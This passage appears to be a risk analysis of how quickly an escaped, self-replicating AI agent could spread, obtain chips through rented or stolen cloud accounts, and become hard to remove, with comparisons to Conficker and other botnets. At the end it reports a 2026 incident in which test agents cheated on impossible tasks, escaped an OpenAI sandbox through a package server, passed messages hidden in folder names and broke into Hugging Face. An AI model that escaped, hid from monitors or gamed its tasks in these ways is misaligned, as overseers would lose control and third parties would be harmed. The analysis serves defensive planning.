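If the doubling time is constant, a single agent takes only about twice as long to reach a million copies as to reach a thousand. Planners who disagree about how many copies amount to entrenchment may therefore still have fairly similar estimates of T, the time from the first unauthorised action to entrenchment. Disagreement about the doubling time matters more, because it could change the estimate from one night to a few months.

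The doubling time also determines how far an agent spreads before anyone responds. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. An agent that doubled daily would have about a thousand copies by then. Someone would probably notice sooner, since every new victim is another chance to detect it. After that, responders would have to remove copies faster than the agent makes them, which means removing at least half of them in every doubling time. That sounds feasible for a well-organised team if the doubling time is a week, but it would require automation if it is an hour.

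The formula describes only the early part of an outbreak. Growth slows as the agent runs out of machines it can break into and use, just as Slammer's growth slowed when it ran out of bandwidth.

### Can current models copy themselves at all?

For several years, researchers tested the steps of self-replication one at a time. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues created RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that cover obtaining money, compute and model weights, installing the weights on new machines and keeping them running there. The five models they tested succeeded at many of the tasks, but the researchers concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication.

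The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracked models' results on 11 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models passed 60 per cent by the summer of 2025. Models did best at the early steps, such as buying compute, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. The institute warned that the tasks were simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in sequence without being noticed.

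Those scores don't give a doubling time, because they don't measure speed. A model that completes a step 60 per cent of the time might take five minutes or five hours to do it. A chain of steps also fails much more often than any single step. An agent with a 60 per cent chance at each of four independent steps would complete all four only about 13 per cent of the time.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested whether models would try to copy themselves by giving agents control of a group of machines. The agents did not have to break in anywhere, so the results are weak evidence of how fast they could spread. Several models copied themselves to an extent that the study considered risky. But when the researchers explicitly forbade the agents to use the group's resources, the replication rate of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 90 to 20 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude models stopped replicating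 entirely. The UK AI Security Institute had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously, though an agent could still try to spread because a criminal had told it to.

### Evidence for doubling in about an hour

In May 2026, Air and colleagues, most of them at Palisade Research, published a test in which an AI agent had to break into another computer, copy a model and its supporting software there, and get the copy running. They counted an attempt as a success only if the new copy answered questions.

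The best openly available model, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33 per cent of the runs in which it did not refuse the task. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81 per cent, up from 6 per cent for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. The Claude models could not access their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. Their scores measure skill at installing a model and don't show that Claude could escape from Anthropic.

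Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per machine. Nobody intervened after the first instruction.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the doubling time. Suppose that every copy keeps trying, that each attempt takes time a, and that a share p of attempts succeeds. The number of copies then grows by a factor of 1 + p per attempt, and the doubling time is

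d = a × ln 2 / ln(1 + p)

If each attempt takes 30 to 60 minutes, the doubling time d is about 35 to 70 minutes at Opus 4.6's success rate and about 1.2 to 2.4 hours at Qwen3.6-27B's. Even if a model succeeded only 6 per cent of the time, the number of copies would double every 6 to 12 hours. A low success rate therefore slows an agent's spread but doesn't stop it, as long as the agent can keep trying without anyone reacting.

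Palisade made a similar calculation with an online simulator. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that Opus made 13,000 copies of itself in twelve hours in the simulation, which works out to one doubling every 53 minutes. The researchers call this an upper limit because the simulator never runs out of weakly defended computers.

Real networks would be much harder for the agent to spread through. Air and colleagues told the agent which machine to attack, planted one easily exploited weakness in it and installed none of the defences a company would normally have. Every target already had the chips needed to run the model. The researchers think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding machines with such chips that are also reachable and poorly defended, but they did not test this.

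That omission matters more for the doubling time than the success rate does. If an agent needs a day to find its next suitable server, it will double about once a day at best, even if copying takes minutes. The evidence for hourly doubling therefore applies to an agent that already has a long list of usable machines. A frontier agent inside a large data centre might have such a list, but an agent searching the open internet probably wouldn't.

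Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compares such test environments to "soft jelly" and argues that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new victim would expose the agent. Another expert makes the same point in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, and adds that an AI as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could not feasibly replicate now because it needs too many resources.

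The objection about traffic concerns detection. A conspicuous transfer shortens the detection delay if someone is watching and reacts, but it doesn't slow the agent. Air and colleagues are less optimistic about detection because companies that work with AI routinely move large models. Those companies also own many of the chips an agent would want. A sudden 100-gigabyte transfer would look odd at a law firm, but a law firm is unlikely to have a machine that could run the model.

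### Evidence for doubling in days

Guan and colleagues released their worm on a closed network of 33 machines, ranging from servers to household devices. They gave each machine common weaknesses found in real companies, but did not tell the worm in advance which ones. In 15 seven-day runs, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8 per cent of the network. The longest chains reached seven generations of copies.

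The worm spread from one machine to about 21 in a week, which is 4.4 doublings, or one roughly every 38 hours on average. The early rate may well have been faster, since a small network soon runs short of targets. On the other hand, the researchers had planted weaknesses throughout the network, and a well-maintained network would have fewer. They also left out features that would have made the worm harder to detect, so the test provides little evidence about how long a real one could hide.

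This worm was far slower than WannaCry but could be harder to stop. An ordinary worm relies on a fixed set of flaws, and repairing those flaws stops it. Guan and colleagues found that their worm could work out a different attack for each machine. If a software update closed one route, the worm could still look for another. It also read published warnings and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended.

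The newest test concerns much cheaper hardware. Two Anthropic researchers, Zhou and Freeman, argued in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (12 October 2026) that small models might be only months away from spreading across devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. They expect a doubling time of days. At three days per doubling, one copy would become a thousand in a month.

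A separate demonstration helps explain the slow pace. According to Nolan, the researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android television boxes costing about $55 each, because no single box had enough memory. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the speed as 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At that speed, the boxes would need more than 40 minutes to produce a thousand tokens, and an agent may have to write many thousands to break into one machine and set up a copy.

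For the replication test, Zhou and Freeman configured eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had to find the machines and get a model running on each. Nolan reports that it reached all eight in four of five trials. It reached seven in the other, according to 华尔街见闻, and it installed a separate model with 8 billion parameters, not its own weights. Smaller models could do many of the steps but failed to combine them. The researchers expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

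Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, wrote on X that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". He objected, in remarks Nolan quotes, that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the instructions explicitly told the programs to spread, and that the target machines required no password. The lack of passwords is the most serious problem for estimating speed, because the test left out the time needed to break in. The explicit instructions matter less, because a criminal would give the same ones.

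The estimate of "days" is thus a projection. Nobody has yet seen an AI model spread by itself across the devices it covers. The estimate roughly matches the 38 hours from the 33-machine network, although the two worms ran on very different hardware. In both studies, people designed the software surrounding the model, and no security team tried to stop the spread.

No replication test suggests a doubling time of a week or more. The closest figure is the six or seven weeks implied by Ånestrand's forecasts. Slow growth is still quite possible, because the tests gave the agents suitable, vulnerable machines, and an agent on the internet would have to find its own.

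The two Anthropic researchers also mention a faster replicator, "a powerful cyber model that breaches datacenters at a high pace", in a passage quoted in Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. Such a model would have the fast connections and chips that television boxes lack, and could come much closer to doubling every hour. But the researchers' experiments did not include one, as The Korea Times reported in *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), and it would need a steady supply of some of the most expensive computers in the world.

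## How quickly could an escaped agent obtain computing power?

Copying a large model's weights to a new machine takes minutes or hours, but the copy can't run without a set of high-end chips. An agent that doubled the number of copies of its weights every hour would have about a thousand after ten hours, but if it had found chips for only 20, responders would face 20 running copies.

The replication tests provide little evidence of how quickly an escaped agent could obtain computing power, because the researchers usually supplied the hardware. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) gave its agents the compute they needed and treated obtaining resources as a separate ability from copying.

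Suppose that an agent can get C chips, that each running copy needs k of them, that a chip costs p dollars an hour and that the agent can spend B dollars an hour. The number of running copies, N, can't exceed the smaller of two limits:

N ≤ min( C/k , B/(k × p) )

If the agent uses chips that somebody else pays for, the second limit disappears, at least until that person sees the bill.

### The chips for one running copy

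Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a useful example because anyone can download it and several operators have published what they needed to run it. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page. Its weights are 1.56 terabytes, far more than one chip's memory can hold, so operators split the model across many chips.

One user on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, reported that Moonshot's model ran on 16 Nvidia H200 chips. Hyperstack, a cloud provider, used 32 older H100s, which have less memory. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for serving customers on a large scale, according to Northflank, another cloud company. An escaped agent has no customers to serve, so the smaller figures are more relevant.

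Starting the model is quick once the files are in place. It took the Hugging Face user 13 minutes and Hyperstack 11. NVIDIA's instructions for another large open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, allow up to 90 minutes for the first launch. These times exclude preparation, when an agent would have to solve problems like those the Hugging Face user had. That user first tried a program that couldn't load Kimi K3 properly on H200s, then had to fix two problems with its replacement.

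One running copy of the model can also power several agents. The 16 H200s handled 54 short requests at once, although each received fewer than 3 tokens per second. The chips could hold about 309,000 tokens of ongoing work in memory, or fewer than 6,000 for each of 54 agents. Long tasks often need many times that, so a few agents per copy is more realistic. Switching off the 16 chips would stop all the agents running on them.

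### What would 1,000 copies cost?

The example below rests on these assumptions:

- Each instance, meaning one running copy of Kimi K3, uses 16 H200s.
- Each chip costs $4.61 an hour. This is the median advertised price for November 2026 that Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, calculated from providers' public listings.
- Every instance runs around the clock, and a month has 30 days.
- The price stays the same however many chips the agent rents, and storage and networking are free.

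| Instances | H200 chips | Cost per day | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | $1,770 | $53,100 |
| 10 | 160 | $17,700 | $531,000 |
| 100 | 1,600 | $177,000 | $5.3 million |
| 1,000 | 16,000 | $1.77 million | $53 million |

The last assumption is the least realistic, since an order for 16,000 chips would probably raise prices or go unfilled. Sarı found providers advertising H200s at anywhere from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour, so 1,000 instances would cost between about $0.8 million and $5.3 million a day. Some customers pay less than the advertised price. For the cheaper H100, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared the $2.74 transaction price with an advertised median of $3.53. A new customer probably couldn't count on a discount.

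The choice of model matters even more than the price. DeepSeek V4 Pro fits on eight H200s, which the cloud provider Spheron rented out for $38.40 an hour in early November, about half the cost of a Kimi K3 instance. Air and colleagues ran a much smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, on a single older A100 chip for $1 to $2 an hour, and it copied itself in a third of their tests. A thousand copies of Qwen3.6-27B would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day, about as much as 14 to 27 copies of Kimi K3.

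An agent that started with one Kimi K3 instance and doubled its number of instances every day would spend about $1.8 million in its first ten days. If it had $5,000 at the start, it would run out of money on the second day.

### Renting chips with money

An agent with an account and a working means of payment could rent chips in minutes from a provider that had some available. Compare GPU Clouds' *GPU Cloud Comparison 2026* (2026) lists several companies that offered self-service access in May 2026 and charged by the minute or second. If the model were the size of Kimi K3, the agent could rent the chips, transfer the model and have the first copy running in about half an hour on a fast connection or about five hours on a slower one.

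Finding available chips may take much longer. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that every type of chip was sold out for rental without a long contract. Even 64 H100s or H200s were hard to find, and half the providers SemiAnalysis asked had none left. Sixty-four H200s would run four copies of Kimi K3. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due to open before August or September. SemiAnalysis helps AI companies find chips and sells data about chip prices, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it also sees deals that never appear on public price lists.

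The shortage had not clearly ended by autumn. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that the price of renting an H200 had risen 160 per cent since January. In Sarı's snapshot of 5 November, 30 per cent of H100 listings were marked as available, compared with 15 per cent for the newer B200 and 10 per cent for the B300. These percentages don't show how many chips a customer could get, because one listing might be for a single machine.

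The agent also needs an income. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible. It earned nothing in any of four runs. A newer model might do better, and a criminal might give an agent the money. But a copy of Kimi K3 that had to support itself would need to earn about $1,770 a day just to keep running.

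### Using somebody else's cloud account

An escaped agent could avoid paying for computing power by using a stolen cloud account, and such an account can be exploited very quickly. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an attack on a customer of Amazon's cloud service in November 2025. The intruder found login credentials that the customer had left exposed online, and gained administrator powers over the account eight minutes after taking them. Brucato and Clark think the intruder relied on AI for much of the work, partly because the attack was so fast.

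Getting chips was harder. The intruder's first five attempts to start a machine with high-end chips failed because Amazon had no capacity. The sixth, for a less powerful machine with eight A100s, succeeded. The intruder shut it down after five minutes, for reasons that remain unclear. Somebody later revoked the intruder's access, before a planned way back in was ready.

The machine's chips had 320 gigabytes of memory in total, too little for Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro but enough for the small models in the replication tests. An agent in the intruder's position could therefore have run several copies of a small model on that one machine that day, but not a large model. The eight minutes are counted from when the intruder took the credentials, so they leave out the time the credentials had already been exposed, which could have been much longer. This is also a single case, which is a weak basis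 for predicting how long another intrusion would take.

Thieves more often want an AI service than the chips behind it. The security company Sysdig, where Brucato and Clark work, calls it "LLMjacking" when somebody uses a stolen cloud account to run AI models at the owner's expense. Security Boulevard's *Novel LLMjacking Attacks Target Cloud-Based AI Models* (2024) reported a worst-case cost of more than $46,000 a day. Later that year, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the potential cost to over $100,000. Those sums would pay for enough rented chips to run about 26 and 56 copies of Kimi K3, respectively. Both figures estimate what a thief could spend and don't show how long a theft usually lasts.

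Such costs make long abuse hard to hide from anyone who checks the bill. As Security Boulevard noted, a thief who uses up an account's whole allowance also stops the owner's AI tools from working. A thief who used less might go undetected for longer. A company that spends millions on cloud computing every week could easily miss one extra copy at $1,770 a day, while a small firm would probably notice within a billing cycle.

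### Buying hardware

Buying servers is the slowest route. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, cites estimates of $320,000 to $420,000 for a server with eight H200s. A copy of Kimi K3 needs two of these servers, which would cost $640,000 to $840,000, as much as renting the chips for 12 to 16 months. Someone would also have to receive the servers, connect them and supply the electricity, so the agent would need human helpers, whether or not they knew they were working for an AI.

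Even well-funded companies struggle to buy the best chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips, which sells for about $600,000 elsewhere, recently sold for $2.8 million in China, where US export controls restrict supply. An agent that paid black-market prices could probably avoid some questions from sellers, but it would get far fewer chips for its money.

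The times in the table below are estimates based on these cases, for a first copy of a model the size of Kimi K3.

| Source of compute | Time to a first copy | Main obstacles | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting | Half an hour to five hours if chips are free; otherwise days or longer | Money, customer checks, scarce chips | The cloud provider and the payment company |
| Stolen cloud account | About the same, once the agent has access | The account's quota, scarce chips | The account's owner and the cloud provider |
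| Buying | Weeks to months | Price, supply, the need for human helpers | Sellers, the helpers and the owner of the building |

### Quotas, checks and alerts

Cloud providers set quotas that cap how much each account can use. A quota limits the loss from one stolen account, but the cap may be high. Security Boulevard's $46,000 estimate assumed that the thief had reached the quota in several regions at once. The accounts most worth stealing belong to companies that already use a lot of AI and therefore have high quotas.

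Identity and payment checks mainly hinder an agent that opens its own account. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that models couldn't pass such checks reliably. An agent that steals an account largely avoids these checks, because the owner has already passed them.

Monitoring tools can also reveal a sudden demand for chips. Fortinet's *AWS GPU Instance Usage Spike* describes an alert for an unexpected rise in requests to start machines with AI chips. Fortinet lists illicit cryptocurrency mining, configuration mistakes and rare but legitimate use as possible causes. An AI agent's requests might look much the same, so a company that already watches for cryptocurrency miners could catch an agent without suspecting AI. But somebody has to read the alert and rule out legitimate use, which could easily take longer than starting the model if the alert arrives on a weekend night.

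Unlike the other limits, scarcity of computing power slows an agent even if nobody is watching. In the attack that Brucato and Clark describe, it stopped the intruder five times in a row. But it is the limit planners can rely on least, because a fall in demand or many new data centres would weaken it without any change in security.

### How an agent might get around the limits

A capable agent might overcome these obstacles by spreading its orders across many sellers. Sarı tracks 75 providers, and each sees only its own customers. An agent that rented two machines from each could run 75 copies of Kimi K3 without placing a large order anywhere. According to SemiAnalysis, some customers also sublet the chips they rent, in which case the provider may not know who is using them. Thieves already sell stolen access to AI services, and Sysdig found that their buyers include people banned by AI companies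 and people in countries under sanctions.

Chinese AI companies have obtained computing power abroad despite US export controls. The controls bar Nvidia's Blackwell chips from China, but the White House said that Moonshot had used some through a facility in Thailand, Tom's Hardware reports. Other Chinese companies rent chips in data centres across Southeast Asia. Nvidia has reportedly responded by telling cloud companies that at least 51 per cent of their services must go to customers from elsewhere. These buyers have lawyers, bank accounts and months to negotiate, so their success is better evidence of what an agent could obtain with a company's secret help than of what it could obtain alone.

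The direct evidence about agents is mixed. Buying compute was among the steps that models did best in the UK AI Security Institute's simplified tests, and the November intrusion suggests that AI can already speed up account takeovers. But 80,000 Hours reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that agents in early 2026 were often in a position to start unmonitored runs but were poor at avoiding detection. An agent that couldn't hide would lose any chips it had obtained once somebody looked.

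*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, argues that a group of agents could get better at obtaining compute even if most of its members fail, because copies that earn more or hide better will outlast the rest. This takes time and many copies, so it matters less in the first hours than in the following months.

### From a handful of copies to thousands

The evidence suggests that an escaped agent would need anywhere from half an hour to several days to obtain enough computing power to run up to about ten copies of a large model. Half an hour would require a fast connection, available chips, and either money or a stolen account with a high quota. Without these, the agent might spend days looking for chips, or fail to find any.

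Getting enough computing power to run thousands of copies of a large model would probably take an escaped agent months, and at least weeks. A thousand instances of Kimi K3 need 16,000 chips. Deals of that size are mostly made by AI companies, which sign four- or five-year contracts for clusters of about 24,000 chips or more, according to SemiAnalysis. An agent could try to assemble the same number from small orders, but it would need more than 200 chips from each of Sarı's 75 providers, and many struggled to supply 64.

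A thousand copies of a small model are more plausible. They would need 1,000 chips, or about 13 per provider, and could run on older types that the largest AI companies want less. With enough money, an agent might obtain these chips in days or weeks. The small model would be far less capable than Kimi K3, so its copies might be worse at earning money and avoiding detection.

Instead of buying or renting chips, an agent could take over a data centre that already holds thousands of suitable ones. It might then start thousands of copies within hours of breaking in, but they would all be in one place, so the data centre's owner could switch them off together. Ten copies spread across ten providers could be harder to remove, and an agent might set those up within days.

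## When does an escaped agent become hard to remove?

Ten copies of a large model at ten cloud providers count as entrenched under the definition used here, because closing any one account would leave nine copies running. But responders might still be able to remove all ten by phoning each provider. The response window closes when the agent becomes hard to remove, and published scenarios rarely explain how responders would recognise that point.

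### Five possible markers

An escaped agent could plausibly become hard to remove as soon as it has a copy at a second independent site, meaning one that a different company would have to switch off. If chips are available, an agent using a model the size of Kimi K3 could have its first outside copy running in half an hour to five hours, and a second copy might take about as long again.

An agent could copy itself to several countries almost as quickly. In the Palisade test, one agent reached machines in four countries in under three hours, although the researchers had prepared the targets. Crossing a border takes an agent almost no extra effort, so this marker matters mainly because it can delay responders, who may need a foreign company's help or a foreign court's order.

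An escaped agent would be harder to remove once it ran on hardware it controlled. No cloud provider can suspend a server that the agent's helpers bought and installed in a rented office, so somebody would have to find the building. Buying such servers would probably take weeks or months.

People or firms might also come to depend on an agent, for example because they use its services or share its income, as in Ånestrand's scenario. They might warn the agent, hide it or go to court to protect it. Building this support would presumably take months, but nobody has observed it happening.

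The existence of dormant copies is the most awkward marker of when an agent becomes hard to remove. A stored copy needs disk space but no AI chips, so an agent could make one within hours of escaping. The copy is harmless until a person or another program starts it on suitable hardware, but it is very hard to find. If the agent uses a model that anyone can download, the weights are on public websites before it escapes, so by this marker there is no response window.

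The times below are rough estimates for a model the size of Kimi K3.

| Marker | When an agent might reach it | What removal would then require |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant copy | Within hours, or before the escape if the weights are public | Finding a file that shows no activity |
| Second independent site | Within hours | Action by at least two companies |
| Copies in several countries | Hours to days | Cooperation across borders, perhaps court orders |
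| Hardware of its own | Weeks to months | A physical search |
| People or firms that depend on it | Months | Overcoming their resistance |

Suppose responders notice an agent six hours after its first unauthorised action. If an agent counts as entrenched once it has a second site, and this one gets a second site after five hours, the responders are an hour too late. If it counts as entrenched only once it has its own hardware, which it obtains after six weeks, they still have almost six weeks to stop it.

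### Conficker: contained but never removed

The best historical evidence on removal comes from botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. Conficker, a worm that built one of the largest botnets, appeared in November 2008. It spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier, but many owners had not installed the patch.

The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, includes measurements from the Conficker worm's first night. At 6 pm on 20 November, about 3,000 infected computers an hour were probing the sensors of SRI International, a research institute. By 9 am the next day, the rate was 115,000 an hour, which implies a doubling time of about three hours. SRI estimated that the worm had infected 1 to 1.5 million computers by late December.

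A coordinated response began only in the last days of January 2009, about ten weeks after the outbreak. Microsoft, security researchers, antivirus companies and the companies that run domains such as .com formed the Conficker Working Group. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's naming system, helped them and waived its fees. The group had no official sponsor. Law enforcement agencies from several governments followed its discussions but did not formally contribute.

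The group tried to stop the worm's author from sending it instructions. Every day, each infected computer generated a list of 250 web addresses and checked them for new instructions. The author needed to register only one of these addresses, so the defenders had to block all of them. Researchers worked out how the worm generated its list, so they could register the addresses first. By 12 February, nine days after a planning meeting in Atlanta, they had registered the addresses for the next ten days.

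Conficker's author adapted quickly. On 16 February researchers identified a version that could receive updates without contacting a listed address. Another version appeared later that month. It would let infected computers update one another directly, and from 1 April it would choose from 50,000 addresses a day. The group had less than three weeks to recruit the organisations that run more than 100 national and other domains. Piscitello (2010) recounts in *Conficker Summary and Review* that some of them refused to block addresses without a court order. He points out that even one day spent getting an order can hamper the response when the list changes daily.

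The defenders also missed one address on 10 March and another on 17 March, and more computers received the new version each time. In all, nearly a million had upgraded. One member wrote to the others on 19 March, "We've lost the battle," though later analysis suggested this was too gloomy.

Most of the infected computers never received the upgrade, and the group kept the author from gaining control of the botnet as a whole. Nearly everyone the Rendon Group interviewed considered this a success. They were judging their own work, but the worst attacks experts had feared never came. The author may never have intended such attacks. The botnet's main known use was to sell fake antivirus software in April 2009.

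Removal went much worse. A year after the outbreak, between 5 and 13 million computers still carried the early versions of the worm. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million infections after six years, long after the attackers had abandoned the network. National programmes to help people clean their computers had no visible effect. The worm disappeared even more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP.

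### Botnets that came back

Srizbi, a botnet that sent spam, lost its control servers in late 2008. The security company FireEye then registered the addresses that infected computers would try next. This worked for about two weeks, until FireEye could no longer afford to keep registering addresses and the criminals regained control.

Emotet grew for much longer before the police stopped it. It appeared in 2014 as a program that stole banking details and became a network that criminals used to deliver other malicious software. German investigators opened a case in August 2018. On 27 January 2021 Europol announced that authorities in eight countries had taken over Emotet's infrastructure, and in April an update from the police removed the program from infected computers. Criminals were rebuilding the network by mid-November.

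Mozi, a program that has infected devices such as routers since 2019, persists although nobody seems to be running it. It has no central server, because every infected device can pass on the program. In late 2023 somebody, either its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out a "kill switch" that replaced the program with a harmless one. Nearly two years later, *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) still counted an average of 12,501 infected devices a day. An earlier study had found about 17,000 in 2022. Mozi was still spreading through the same flaws as before, which many owners had never fixed.

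### How an AI agent would differ

An escaped agent that runs on a large model would need much scarcer hardware than these botnets did. Conficker ran on ordinary office and home computers and used so little of their capacity that many owners noticed nothing. A large model needs expensive chips, and whoever pays for them has a good reason to check how they are being used. Conficker's slow clean-up is therefore a poor guide to how long a large model would survive, though it is a better guide for small models on household devices and for programs that an agent leaves behind.

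Botnets also had human operators. Police could arrest them, and defenders could block their orders to the infected computers. If a copy of an agent has its own weights, it can keep planning without outside orders, so defenders would have to find each copy or take away its chips. Conficker's author produced a new version four days after the working group announced itself, and an agent that could write its own updates might need less time.

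### Could scattered agents survive a determined search?

Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, warned that AI was approaching a point of no return and called for a nonproliferation treaty. He was concerned about an agent that can copy itself and also change its behaviour to avoid being shut down. He argued that removing every copy could take too many resources, because the agent could spread again from a single surviving copy.

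The post prompted a debate among AI safety researchers. Some argued that agents of roughly human ability could survive even a concerted effort to eliminate them. The agents could divide into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own hardware and ways of hiding. They could rent chips from companies that ask few questions, pay people to buy more in shops, or set up fake start-ups. One participant had just rented three machines with eight H100 chips each without an identity check. Insurgent groups and hacker networks have been hard to eliminate for similar reasons.

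The sceptics replied that survival at the margins of society would not amount to a catastrophe. The agents would spend much of their effort hiding and would have far less compute than AI companies. The more they did, the easier they would be to find. Authorities might struggle to prevent their crimes, but could more easily stop them from spending the proceeds on chips. The sceptics were more worried about the millions of AI systems that people deploy deliberately, some of which have access to sensitive work.

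The two sides disagree mostly about how much a small surviving population of agents would matter. Even in the main defence of the survival argument, the world could keep rogue agents away from most chips, and the agents' position would worsen as companies and governments guarded new chips more carefully. That defence includes no claim that the agents would get even 5 per cent of the supply.

A simple model helps test the claim about survival. Suppose that responders remove a share q of the cells each month, and that each remaining cell then founds g new ones on average. Starting from N₀ cells, the number after m months is

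N = N₀ × [(1 − q)(1 + g)]^m

The population shrinks only if (1 − q)(1 + g) is less than 1. The table shows how many whole months it takes for the expected number of cells to fall from 100 to below one.

| Share removed each month | No new cells | One new cell per two survivors | One new cell per survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 7 months | 17 months | Never |
| 80 per cent | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months |

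So a population of 100 cells could plausibly last for months against competent opponents, and indefinitely if it replaced the cells it lost. But replacing cells costs money, and the chips alone for 100 cells, each running one copy of Kimi K3, would cost about $177,000 a day. Income on that scale tends to attract attention.

The model also assumes that responders remove a fixed share of cells each month. This leaves out the most doubtful part of the survival argument, which is that cells running the same AI model may make similar choices, so finding one could show responders how to find the rest. Something like this happened with Conficker. By 30 March 2009, researchers had worked out how to recognise an infected computer, and several makers of network scanners quickly added the method to their products. A capable agent might vary its methods enough to prevent this, but its cells would be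 near-identical copies, unlike the insurgents and hackers in the comparison, who were different people.

The sceptics' case is stronger for large models, whose chips are expensive and come from few manufacturers, than for small ones, which can run on older chips that nobody tracks. Controls on new chips wouldn't recover those already sold, and small models are improving, so the same hardware could run a more capable agent each year. Mozi shows that a population can persist for years without growing much, but it has nobody to improve it, so it offers little reassurance about an agent that improves in the meantime.

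Rogue agents might also interfere with an attempt to slow AI development, because they would not join a pause that the companies agreed to. The sceptics answered that a world able to agree on a pause could also agree to restrict the agents' compute. This seems right for most of the compute supply, though some agents would still be running.

### Slow removal and early action

Acting early matters a lot if removal takes months. Suppose the number of cells doubles every day at first, and responders can later halve it each month while preventing new ones. Waiting one more day at the start leaves twice as many cells to remove, which adds a month to the clean-up.

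That is a reason to act quickly, but it doesn't show that the agent will become entrenched within hours. The time it takes to remove a network is a poor guide to how long it took to grow. Conficker spread overnight, while Emotet had been around for nearly seven years when the police took it over, and both proved hard to eliminate. A planner who cites the difficulty of removal as proof that the response window is short still has to show how fast the agent would reach the chosen marker.

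A response can still help after the first window has closed. The Conficker Working Group started ten weeks late, when more than a million computers were already infected, and still prevented the worm's author from controlling most of them. Responders who were too late to delete every copy of an agent's weights could still close its accounts and block its access to chips, so few of the remaining copies would be able to run.

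Whether an agent has already stored a copy of itself elsewhere affects how drastic the early measures should be. An official may hear that shutting down a whole cloud region tonight is the last chance to eliminate the agent. If a copy already exists outside that region, the shutdown can't eliminate it. The official would then have to justify the shutdown by the damage it would prevent, and compare it with less drastic steps such as suspending the accounts that are running the agent.

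## How long did the real incidents of 2026 take to detect and stop?

In the best-documented incident of 2026, AI agents took less than 13 hours to get from one compromised machine to administrative control of several groups of machines. The victim, Hugging Face, stopped them without knowing whose they were. OpenAI, which was running the agents, realised what they had done a week later, nine days after they first broke in. In several other cases, the people affected didn't hear about the incident for months.

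Most of the timings come from the two companies, Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) on 27 July. OpenAI published a technical report in August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, were outside investigators. They worked at OpenAI for six days on behalf of METR, with Greenblatt on contract from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They studied what the agents did and why, but their remit didn't include OpenAI's own investigation, so they don't confirm when OpenAI noticed each event.

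The accounts sometimes differ by several hours. For example, OpenAI dates the agents' first command on an outside machine to 08:30 on 9 July, but according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the IT firm noze's summary of the July timeline, they were running commands there from 04:01. All times here are in UTC.

### From a test at OpenAI to a break-in at Hugging Face

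The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, and switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents could still install software from Artifactory, a package server inside OpenAI's network, and they escaped the sandbox through that server.

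Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible, and these agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198.

At 00:06 on 8 July, agents used the package server to reach a public website. That afternoon they began to leave each other messages in folder names on the server. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

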